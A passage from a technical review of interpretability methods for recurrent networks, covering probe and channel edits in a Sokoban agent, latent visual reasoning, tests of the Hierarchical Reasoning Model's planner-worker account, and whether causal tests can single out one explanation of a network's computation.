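The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but using it to edit the hidden state has almost no effect on behaviour. The agent therefore does not necessarily use a variable that a probe can read, at least not in the form the probe found. The best case also needs its own control, because an edit that made the agent move at random would produce a given direction 25% of the time in a single try, but about 58% of the time at least once in three independent tries.

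Bush and colleagues could steer the agent's route in over 90% of levels, while the agent probe here had an average effect of only 7.1%. Taufeeque and colleagues say that causal effects on hard levels are visible only with their method. This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it, because the studies also differ in the trained network, the levels, the squares edited and the definition of success. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route. The 2024 study edited only the current square of the agent, box or target, so the rest of the board still held the old plan. Its researchers suspect that this contradiction caused some of the failures. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. When they set α too high, the agent moved at random. Running both methods on the same network and levels would settle the question.

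The 2024 study also explains why waiting helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the readings of the box plan improve by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other games. If the agent circles to gain time, waiting should work equally well. When the researchers replaced each circle with a pause of the same length, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

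They were less sure that the agent searches. They found no sign that it scores several complete plans and picks the best. The waiting time a level needed was also unrelated to how much work a standard search algorithm had to do on it.

### From probes to single channels

In a later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 maps of the hidden state without using probes. They found that 59 of these maps, which they call channels, hold parts of the plan. For example, one channel is active at the squares from which a box will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover the more distant future, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

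They tested this classification by erasing the memory of selected channels. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board, which keeps the channel's activity closer to normal than permanent zeroing would. Erasing the memory of the 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

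Editing the channels directly also changed behaviour more often than editing along the probes' directions. For the agent's movements, the score was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% at best with the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They add that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included moments when it was. This may also partly explain the low score in 2024. For boxes, the gain was small (86.3% against 82.5%). The probe figures come from the earlier study's sample of positions, so the comparison is not exact. The channels that pass the next move to the output scored 99.7%, but they come after the plan, so this score is little help in understanding how the plan forms.

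### What the weights add

Once they knew which channels held the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could read how it grows from the convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. The kernels do four things:

1. Some respond to the board and start a route next to a box, a target or the agent.
2. Others extend a route by copying its activity to the next square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning.
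3. Walls produce negative activity, which the same extension kernels carry back along a route until it disappears.
4. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

The pictures from Bush and colleagues showed bad routes vanishing. Negative activity from walls explains at least some of these cases. Given this explanation, changing the negative values at a wall to positive ones should make the network plan a route straight through the wall, and in the researchers' example it did. Over 512 levels, the same edit prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative activity also has other roles.

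The agent usually chooses the shortest route for a box, but the kernels indicate that it does so only because short routes are complete sooner, not because it compares lengths. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. It chose the longer one, which a designer might not have wanted. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

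The kernels are stronger evidence than a probe. A probe can be trained to find something the network doesn't use, while the kernels are part of the network and take part in every game it plays. The kernels also show where a value came from and where it goes next, not just that it is present at a square. An account based on kernels can also predict failures on inputs nobody has tried. If each extension of a route kept 80% of the activity (an illustrative figure), only 11% would remain after ten squares, so long routes should fade on large boards. They do fade, and the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25.

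The account is still incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning, and nobody can yet say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. The researchers assigned the labels by hand, and some of the kernels they show are averages over many channels. But they found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from other seeds, with an automatic method that matched their box and agent labels fairly well (an F1 of 73.7%).

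In COG, the controller computes the memory's gates at each step, so the fixed weights alone don't show what the vSTM keeps. A tester would have to record the gates along with the state. If the forget gate for one map falls to 0.1 when the square appears, the network is very unlikely to use that map's old content afterwards, even if a probe can still decode it.

### When there is another route to the image

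An edit may have no effect because the network can get the same information elsewhere. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, examined vision-language models that do part of their reasoning in hidden states instead of words. They replaced these states with noise, or with states from a blank image or from an example with a different answer. In one model, UniVLR, accuracy changed by at most half a point. The model could still attend to its original representation of the image when it answered, so it didn't need the states that were supposed to do the reasoning.

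They then built a model in which information from the image can reach the answer only through the hidden state. The first 21 layers of an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, process the image and the question together, producing a state h for the question's words and a set of visual features v. The model then applies an adapted version of the 21st layer three more times. Each time, the layer reads the same v, and the new h is the average of the old h and the layer's output. Before answering, the model discards v and everything else it has stored about the image, so the rest of the network receives only the final h and the question's text.

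On V*, a set of 191 questions about details in large photographs, the model scored 81.2%. Replacing the final state with one from an example with a different answer lowered this to 14.0%. A state from a blank image gave 36.1%, and noise gave 35.6%, about what the original model scored without any image. The swapped state did much worse than noise, as one would expect if the model followed the other example's content, but the drop in accuracy doesn't measure this directly. Ye and colleagues used a more direct measure when they copied RecurrentVLM's cache between games. They counted how many answers followed the game the cache came from.

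Even so, Park and colleagues write that the sensitivity "does not by itself establish visually grounded recurrent computation". They designed the model so that image information could reach the answer only through the hidden state h, so replacing h was bound to affect the answer. Replacing h would cause the same drop even if the extra updates had added nothing to it.

They also ruled out the possibility that the swap merely disturbed the question. On another benchmark, MMVP, they swapped the states between two images that share the same question, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. But if the state carries everything about the image, the edited run is equivalent to an ordinary run on the other image. Each question has two options and the two images have opposite answers, so accuracy has to be 100 − 73.3 = 26.7%. The result confirms that no image information bypasses the state but, like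 swapping COG's entire hidden state, it can't show how the model reached its answer.

In the more informative crossed-state test, Park and colleagues combined the initial question state h from one image with the visual features v from another. If the updates use v, the right features should move a wrong h towards the correct answer, and the wrong features should move a right h away from it. They then repeated each combination with the connections from the question to the visual features blocked. If v acts through these connections, blocking them should remove its effect.

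Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing wrong features with right ones raises accuracy by 16 points when the connections are open and by 1 point when they are blocked. The 15-point difference is the part of the effect that depends on reading the image during the updates. The measured differences were +14.8 points for right features with a wrong state and −14.8 for the reverse. The extra updates therefore use the image, and the effect is in the predicted direction.

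The updates to h help more on some tasks than on others. Without them, the model answers from the initial h and gets 75.4% of V* questions right, only 11 fewer than the full model. On MMVP, the updates raise the share of image pairs with both answers right from 22.7% to 52.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference on V* may be due to chance.

Finally, Park and colleagues restored the model's access to its original representation of the image while leaving the final state damaged. Accuracy rose from 35.6% to 44.5% with a noisy state, but only from 14.0% to 17.4% with a swapped one, perhaps because the image has to outweigh a definite wrong answer from the swapped state. A second route can make up for some of the damage even in a model trained without it, and in UniVLR it hid the damage almost completely.

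In COG, the network can answer without the vSTM if the circle is visible or if the controller holds a second copy of its colour. If patching the vSTM between images has no effect, the tester can patch the controller as well. If the answer changes only when both patches come from the run with the yellow circle, the network does not rely on the vSTM alone.

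## Worked example: the two levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow high-level state, supposedly the planner, and a fast low-level state, the worker. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* attributes the network's results on Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI to this hierarchy and its different timescales. Several groups have since retrained altered versions of the model and traced and edited its states, so this claim can illustrate most of the tests described so far.

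If the planner-and-worker account is correct, a network with only one level should do clearly worse, and the high level should hold a plan that guides the low level on every kind of puzzle.

### Two states and an outer loop

Each level is a transformer with four layers, and each state holds a vector of 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. If x is the encoded puzzle, z_L the low-level state and z_H the high-level state, the updates are

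z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The network updates the low level twice and the high level once, then repeats this sequence. These six updates form a segment. Only the low level receives the puzzle directly, and the network reads its answer for every cell from the high level alone. The network runs up to 16 segments, each continuing from where the previous one ended. This repetition of segments is the outer loop.

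After each segment, the network also uses z_H to estimate the value of halting and the value of continuing. Halting is worth 1 if the current answer is completely right and 0 otherwise. Continuing is worth as much as the better of the two options after the next segment. If the estimates are 0.7 for halting and 0.6 for continuing, the network halts.

HRM's training compares the network's answer with the correct one after every segment, whereas COG's checks only the last pondering step for each image. HRM's high level therefore has to contain a usable answer at the end of each segment, so finding the current answer there wouldn't show that the high level plans.

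### Retraining without the hierarchy

In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published its own tests of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a score of 32% on 100 hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-1, compared with the 41% that HRM's designers reported on public tasks. A score of 32% was impressive for a network with 27 million parameters, but large models have since far surpassed it.

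ARC Prize then replaced the two levels with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the training procedure unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two models performed equally well with a single outer loop. HRM outperformed the transformer when both used more loops, but its lead shrank as the number of loops grew further.

Some of HRM's lead may come from extra computation. In each segment, HRM runs six updates of four layers, or 24 layers. A transformer of the same width and size has about eight layers, so it does a third as much computation per segment. A fairer replacement would run its layers three times per segment.

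The outer loop made a bigger difference. Adding one refinement to a single pass raised accuracy by 13 points, and eight loops doubled accuracy. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 loops but tested with only one scored over 15 points more than a network trained and tested with one. Extra loops at test time added less. Much of the outer loop's benefit remains even when the network has no chance to refine its answer, whereas the planner-and-worker account emphasizes what the network does while solving a puzzle.

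On ARC-AGI, HRM also can't plan in the sense of working out what the task requires. It sees only the input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not the other examples of the rule. During training, it learns to associate each identifier with a transformation, so it can't handle a puzzle whose identifier is new. When ARC Prize left out the other 560 tasks and trained it on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%. So at test time, the two levels can at most work out how to apply a rule the network has already learned.

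One could check this by giving a trained network one puzzle's grid with another puzzle's identifier. If the identifier selects the rule, the network should apply the other puzzle's transformation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines the role of such identifiers in a smaller relative of HRM, under the name "identity conditioning".

Sudoku allows a more direct comparison because its rules never change. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Leo Rodrigues and Jian Kang compared HRM with networks of similar size on 500 very hard Sudokus. A single-pass transformer filled in about 61% of the cells correctly but solved at most 0.4% of the puzzles. A recurrent transformer with only one state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM, and another version solved 48.4%. Repeated processing is clearly important here, but a second level seems unnecessary for reaching HRM's accuracy.

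However, these are the best results from several points in training, chosen by their scores on the test puzzles. The recurrent transformer solved 34.4% after two passes through the training data, 51.4% after four and 25.4% after six. The other version fell from 48.4% to 9.6% between the fourth and sixth passes. Networks with a single state can evidently match HRM, but these two did so only briefly.

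### The case for two states

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed as a simpler alternative to HRM, uses one small network for both kinds of update. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) writes them as

z ← f(z + y + x)

y ← f(z + y)

where y is the slow state and z the fast one. The weights in f are the same in both lines, and f can tell the two jobs apart only by what it receives, most obviously by whether the puzzle x is included. A version with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of the Sudokus, compared with HRM's 55.0%, so a separate planning module is not needed for good performance.

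The second state does seem to help. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a TRM with a single, directly updated state reached over 99% accuracy on its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% on new ones. The paper attributes the benefit of y to regularisation, meaning that its slow, delayed updates keep the network from fitting the training puzzles too closely. The late decline of Rodrigues and Kang's single-state networks could have the same cause. This is a good argument for two timescales, but it would hold even if neither state contained a plan.

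### Does the state settle?

HRM's training method assumes that the state stops changing once the network has solved the puzzle. If F stands for a whole segment, a solved state z* should be a fixed point, with z* = F(z*, x). The effect of the weights θ on this state is then

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ,

where J contains the derivatives of F with respect to the state. To save memory, HRM's training leaves out the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which is reasonable only if J is small. With a single unit and J = 0.1, the true gradient is 1.1 times the approximate one. With J = 0.9, it is ten times as large.

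*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) tested whether the state settles. It treated the two levels as one, partly because ablations in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) had found little benefit from the hierarchy. On hard Sudokus like those in training, HRM kept the right answer once it found it. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it remained stable only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it never solved a puzzle with a single empty cell.

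The fixed-point assumption therefore fails on puzzles much easier than those in the training data. When Ren and Liu added partly completed copies of the training puzzles to the training set, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The design can learn to keep a solution, but training on the original set alone did not teach it to do so reliably.

Ren and Liu also found that HRM rarely approaches the solution to a hard puzzle gradually. The error falls at first, stays roughly constant for several segments, and then drops to zero almost at once. Averaging over puzzles hides this pattern. If ten puzzles are solved suddenly, one per segment, the average error still falls smoothly by a tenth per segment. A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence that the network improves its answer step by step.

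When HRM fails, its state either keeps changing without settling or settles on a false fixed point, which gives a wrong answer. In one example with both a true and a false fixed point, the starting state determined which one HRM reached first. Ren and Liu counted repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes. The count rose slightly between the false point and the true one before falling to zero, so a process that only ever reduced this count would get stuck at the false point.

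Rodrigues and Kang measured how far the high-level state moved in each segment, averaged over the grid cells. In solved puzzles, this distance fell from about 3.0 to 0.09, while in failed ones the state kept oscillating. They see this as support for the false fixed points, but oscillation fits the wandering failures better.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" rather than reasoning, mainly because most segments linger near a false fixed point instead of improving the answer. They also cite how much HRM benefits from extra attempts. Taking a vote over its answers to nine copies of a puzzle with relabelled digits raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Accuracy reached 96.9% when they also included easier puzzles in training and combined votes from ten stages of training.

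"Guessing" seems too strong a word. Blind guessing would almost never fill dozens of empty cells correctly, and a systematic search can also get stuck and benefit from fresh starts. The votes also included only attempts in which HRM's halting mechanism had triggered a stop, so they used the model's own evaluation of its answers. The results do rule out that HRM works steadily towards the solution on every puzzle. They can't show what either level contributes, because Ren and Liu didn't separate the two.

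Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tried to build stability into a new network. They rewrote the updates as a differential equation, dz/dt = F(z, x) − z, and added training penalties that push the network towards a stable equilibrium. Their network, with 5 million parameters, solved 93.7% of the hard Sudokus, compared with 45.9% for HRM when they trained it on their own, more limited hardware.

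They call the network a contraction mapping. A contraction always brings two states closer together:

‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ c · ‖a − b‖, with c < 1.

A contraction can't have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. HRM is therefore not a contraction on puzzles where Ren and Liu found more than one fixed point. Es'kin and Smorkalov's penalties don't guarantee a contraction, because they apply only around the states the network reaches in training.

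Stability also probably doesn't explain much of the high score. In one comparison, the penalty for not being at an equilibrium raised accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.9%. In another, a penalty based on a necessary condition for stability lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 77.9%. The first penalty doesn't discourage false fixed points, because they are equilibria too. The network also differs from HRM in many other ways, such as the noise added to its state during training.

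### Editing the two states

Rodrigues and Kang ran the released versions of HRM for all 16 segments and edited the state of one level at a time, either setting it to zero or replacing it with the state from another puzzle. The table shows the change in percentage points. For Sudoku, the measure is the share of cells filled correctly, which is 81.8% without edits in the zeroing tests and 78.3% in the swapping tests. For mazes, it is the share of valid paths from start to goal, which is 93.5% and 92.0%, respectively.

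| Edit | Sudoku cells | Valid maze paths |
|---|---|---|
| High level zeroed in every segment | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| High level zeroed in the last segment | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Low level zeroed in every segment | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Low level zeroed in a single segment | at most −1.0 | at most −4.5 |
| High level swapped in the fifth segment | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| High level swapped in the last segment | −66.7 | −26 |
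| Low level swapped in the fifth segment | −2.3 | −43.2 |

In Sudoku, swapping the high level with another puzzle's in the last segment leaves only 11.6% of cells correct. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11% of cells, so we would expect this result if the network gave the other puzzle's answer. In Rodrigues and Kang's example, the network even overwrites some of the given digits to fit the other puzzle. This is strong evidence that the high level holds the current solution.

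The swap in the fifth segment is more surprising, because the network still has many segments left to read the original puzzle and correct itself. It mostly fails, although it recovers far better from an early zeroing, which lowers the result by 6.8 points in the first segment. Ren and Liu's false fixed points may explain this. A grid that solves the other puzzle has no repeated digits, so a network that mainly reduces conflicts would tend to keep it.

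Rodrigues and Kang also froze the high level. Freezing it early lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and freezing it later had a smaller effect. They interpret this as gradual refinement. But the network's answer comes from the high level, so freezing that state has much the same effect as stopping the network early, and the result adds little to the accuracy curve. It is also an average over 1,000 puzzles, so it can't distinguish gradual refinement from individual puzzles being solved suddenly at different times.

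### Why one zeroing can do more damage than sixteen

Zeroing the high level only in the last segment does more damage than zeroing it in every segment, in both Sudoku and mazes. Rodrigues and Kang don't explain why, but the update equations narrow down the possible causes. If the zeroing happens at the start of a segment, both runs enter the last segment with the same puzzle and a zeroed high level, so only the low-level state can differ.

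The low level must therefore carry something over from earlier segments. Ren and Liu write in their appendix that the low level starts afresh in each segment, but Rodrigues and Kang and Es'kin and Smorkalov describe both states as carrying over. If the low level started afresh, the two ways of zeroing should have given the same result.

The difference may arise because the low level adapts to the high level. After 15 normal segments, it has adapted to a high level that contains an answer, and suddenly removing that answer creates a combination of states that never occurs in training. When the high level is missing from the start, the low level may take over some of its role. A tester could check this by zeroing the high level in the last segment and copying in the low-level state from a run in which the high level was always zeroed. If the low level is responsible, the loss on Sudoku should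 shrink from 26.0 to 19.3 points.

The zeroing results also make it harder to call the low level mere scratch space in Sudoku. Zeroing it once barely reduces performance, but zeroing it in every segment reduces performance as much as zeroing the high level. The 19.3-point drop is larger than even 16 separate losses of 1 point would produce. The network can apparently rebuild the low-level state after one interruption, but not when it is interrupted in every segment.

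All these figures may include some damage from the zeros themselves. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* notes that normalisation keeps TRM's fast state at a fixed distance from zero. HRM normalises its states in a similar way, so it probably never produces an all-zero state.

### A metric that hides the effect

In mazes, zeroing the high level seems to matter on some metrics but not on others. Rodrigues and Kang's mazes have 30 by 30 cells, most of which are walls or open squares that the network only has to copy. The table shows the change in percentage points when they zeroed each level in every segment.

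| Measure | High level zeroed | Low level zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| All cells correct | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Path cells correct | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Start and goal connected | −26.0 | −7.0 |
| Valid path from start to goal | −32.5 | −8.5 |

A loss of 0.8% is about seven of the 900 cells in each maze. One missing cell is enough to break a path, so a small average error can ruin many solutions. A tester who had decided in advance to measure accuracy across all cells would have concluded that neither level mattered.

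Path validity is also an imperfect measure, because it would not show whether zeroing made the network take valid detours. HRM produces a valid path in about 93% of mazes, but Ren and Liu report that only 74.5% of its answers are exactly right.

The swaps suggest that the two levels play different roles in mazes than in Sudoku. Before the last segment, replacing the high-level state with one from another maze has little effect, while replacing the low-level state makes roughly half of the valid paths invalid. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low level carries the path while the network works on it, and that the high level matters most when the network gives its answer.

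This is plausible but less certain than the result for Sudoku. Zeroing the low-level state once has little effect, so the network doesn't need what is stored there at that moment. A state from a different maze may do more damage because it contains a misleading path, or just because it conflicts with the walls of the current maze. Counting how many cells of the other maze's path appear in the answer would help tell these explanations apart. If the network follows a path in the swapped state, these cells should appear far more often than by chance.

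The network also makes most of its progress on mazes in the first two segments. The share of valid paths rises from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levels off at about 93%. This leaves little slow planning for the high level to do in later segments.

### Variables that a probe can read

Linear probes on either state predicted whether a digit conflicts with another in its row, column or box with 87% to 88% accuracy in the last segment. Rodrigues and Kang summarise such results as about 90% accuracy, but some of the scores are little better than always predicting the more common outcome. A probe for whether a cell is correct scored 82.5% on the high-level state, but HRM gets about 82% of cells right, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well. The probe for valid maze paths scored 95.7%, but about 93% of paths are valid.

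Erasing the directions the probes found hardly changed HRM's behaviour, and no more than erasing random directions did. HRM therefore doesn't depend on these directions, but it may still use information about conflicts, which could be spread over several directions. Probes trained from different seeds for the same variable found directions with a cosine of only about 0.71. Testing whether HRM uses the variable would require erasing all the directions that carry it, as with COG's colours.

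Rodrigues and Kang also trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Removing the 50 most active of its 2,048 features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, but removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They conclude that HRM's computation is distributed and does not depend on a small set of features.

A simpler possible explanation is that much of the loss in both cases comes from the autoencoder's failure to reproduce the state exactly. Of the 2,048 features, 1,799 were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. If the 50 random features were drawn from the whole set, only about six would have been active more often than that, so removing all 50 should do little. The missing control is to pass the state through the autoencoder without removing any features.

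### What remains of the planner and the worker

The two levels play different roles in the trained network. Editing one has different effects from editing the other, which makes HRM easier to investigate than a network with a single state. The TRM results suggest that the hierarchy may also improve training. HRM still led the transformer by up to 5 points on ARC-AGI, though extra computation may account for part of that lead.

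But the roles of the two levels don't match their names. In Sudoku, the high-level "planner" holds the current answer, as it must, because training reads the answer from it after every segment. In mazes, the natural plan would be a route, but the route seems to be in the low-level "worker" until the end. The division of work therefore depends on the task, and it is wrong to say that the high level does the planning in general.

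None of these studies defines what a plan would be and then changes it. A tester could do this with mazes that have two equally short routes. The tester would find small changes to a maze, away from both routes, that make HRM switch from one route to the other, and then copy the high-level state early on between the runs on the original and changed mazes. If the high-level module does the planning, HRM should then output the route from the run that supplied the state, and copying only the low-level state should not cause this switch. Swapping states between unrelated mazes is a less fair test, because a plan for one maze is useless in another and the network might discard it for that reason.

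Another prediction is that changing one cell of a planner's state should affect distant parts of the grid, while changing a worker's state should have mostly local effects. Miyanishi and Morimura, in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), propose measuring this spread in both HRM and TRM by disturbing individual cells, objects or cycles. Even a clear difference would not establish that the high level plans, because a state that only holds the answer could also influence the whole grid.

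## Why the evidence can fit more than one procedure

Suppose a network sees one coloured object, then another after the first has disappeared, and must classify their colours as the same or different. Two hypothetical networks, A and B, are both correct 96% of the time. Network A stores the first colour and compares it with the second, as its designers intended. Network B uses the first colour to prepare an answer for every possible second colour. After a red object, it stores "same" for red and "different" for the other 18 colours, then looks up the answer when the second object appears.

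A's memory has five units, each 0 or 1, which allows 32 codes. Red is 00011, blue is 00101 and green is 00111. B's memory has 19 units, one for each possible second colour, each set to 1 for "same" or 0 for "different". In the table below, values are copied from a run in which the first object was blue into a run in which it was red.

| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
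| Attention | first object, then second | first object, then second |
| Retrained without memory | 50% | 50% |
| Memory zeroed between images | 50% | 50% |
| Linear probe for the first colour | 100% | 100% |
| Whole memory copied | "same" for blue only | "same" for blue only |
| One unit copied | "same" for green only | "same" for red and blue |

All the tests except the last give the same result for A and B because B's prepared answers contain exactly the same information as the first colour. Even a probe for "would the answer be 'same' if a blue object came next?" works on A, which has prepared no such answer.

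Copying a single unit separates the networks because it gives B a memory that no first object could produce. Copying B's unit for blue leaves its unit for red unchanged, so both colours now match. In A, copying the middle unit changes 00011 to 00111, the code for green. A's memory always holds one code, so it can match at most one colour whatever the tester copies. The tester has to try every second colour with the same edited memory to see the difference, and few people would do that unless they had already thought of B.

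Sometimes no edit can separate two accounts. Suppose A also had 19 memory units, one for each colour, and compared colours by multiplying each unit by a matching unit for the second object and adding the results. Copying the unit for blue would then have the same effect as in B. "Compares the colours" and "looks up a prepared answer" would describe the same mechanism.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

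In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for explaining a network's internal steps can single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters can be uniquely determined from the data. Their networks were small enough for them to try a very large number of candidate explanations.

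The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this by checking for "a or b, but not both", or for "a without b, or b without a". There are 56 such procedures with formulas up to three levels deep.

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for every part of the network that still computes XOR when everything else is removed, and then for every way to label that part's units as logic gates consistent with their activity. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. Second, they started from a procedure and looked for groups of units where swapping values between runs always had the predicted effect. They tried only two of the 56 procedures this way, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings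 in total.

The 159 mappings are more worrying than the labellings, although there are fewer of them. A labelling only has to fit the activity, as with a probe, whereas the mappings had an interchange accuracy of 100%. They also didn't need the flexible transformations that let Sutter and colleagues map almost any network to any algorithm. The counts do exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since they treat the same procedure at two locations as two explanations, and some of the 85 parts may differ only by a superfluous connection. But two different procedures both passed, however the explanations are counted.

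As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Larger networks were too big to search completely, but in one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

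Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is somewhat encouraging for COG, whose network learned 44 tasks together. COG's questions also give a wrong explanation more chances to fail, because two objects with 19 possible colours make 361 colour pairs, while XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise. However, the COG network is vastly larger than the logic-gate networks.

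Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because an explanation with one extra unit isn't obviously worse. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including by showing that the parts it leaves out have no effect. They also recommend combining several kinds of tests. Both suggestions would help with A and B only if one of the tests edits part of the memory.

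### When training runs find different solutions

A and B could also be two training runs of the same design. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions but gave the same outputs on the kind of data used in training. The solutions fell into a handful of classes, and a network's activity on familiar inputs only partly predicted its class.

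Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found more agreement in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four recurrent designs, including the GRU, which COG uses as its controller. In one task, the network had to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A typical network had a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible combinations, and unstable fixed points between them that steered the state towards one or another.

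How similar the networks looked depended on the measure. When the researchers tested how well a linear transformation could align two networks' activity, the results differed systematically between designs and activation functions. In some cases, a trained network was more similar to an untrained one of the same type than to a trained one of another type. But graphs of which fixed points led to which were very similar across all designs.

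This suggests that networks can share a procedure even if their activity looks different, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Before comparing the graphs, the researchers discarded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have had a different solution. Any correct procedure also needs all eight memory states, just as it needs all 19 for COG's colours, so finding them does little to show which procedure a network uses.

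The states don't even have to be fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained new networks on the same kind of memory task with the loss

L′ = L + λ · S,

where L is the error on the task and S measures how well the new network's activity predicts that of an ordinary network through a linear transformation. They left out the activity that directly produces the output, which has to be similar if both networks are right. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting networks remembered the signals in constantly changing activity instead of at fixed points.

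In another of their tasks, the network had to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, chosen by a cue. All 40 networks trained in the ordinary way, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, stored the total as a position along a line of fixed points. Training with the penalty, however, produced a network with oscillating activity that didn't store the total at fixed points. The agreement among the 40 networks is good evidence about what ordinary training produces, but it doesn't show that no other solution exists.

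Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined what makes separately trained networks similar. They compared 3,400 networks on four tasks. One task was to judge which of two pulses, separated by a delay of 5 to 20 steps, was stronger, which resembles COG's comparison of a remembered circle with a visible square. Lengthening the delay made the networks' dynamics and their performance at twice the training delay more similar across seeds, but made their weights less similar. Increasing network size and adding regularisation made all three more similar.

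A procedure found in one network is therefore more likely to hold for others if the task is demanding. But Huang and colleagues measured average distances between networks, and a small average can hide a minority with a different solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, although the relative independence of the units behind one rhythm largely persisted across runs. It recommends repeating the training to separate robust features from accidents of a single run.

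If a tester finds the intended procedure in one COG network, they can say with 95% confidence only that more than 5% of such training runs would produce it. Once the corresponding units in each network are known, the tester may be able to check other seeds by repeating only the edit that distinguishes the main rival procedures, which here is copying a single unit.

Researchers should also report the results for each network separately. If copying one unit makes two colours match in every trial for half of the networks and in no trial for the rest, the average is 50%, even though no network has that result.

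### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

The tests on A and B are easy to judge because we know how both networks work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) likewise tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that is already understood, the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

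They first removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only some of the games. These 385 perform small general functions, such as forming part of an adder, that one game happens to need during start-up, although a similar result in a brain might suggest that some cells are specialised for Donkey Kong.

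Recording the chip's activity was just as misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that the researchers show have no direct role in setting that brightness. The researchers also summarised the whole chip's activity in six components, which included the clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Both are real parts of the chip's operation, but they reveal little about how it computes. An analysis of how the chip's regions influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

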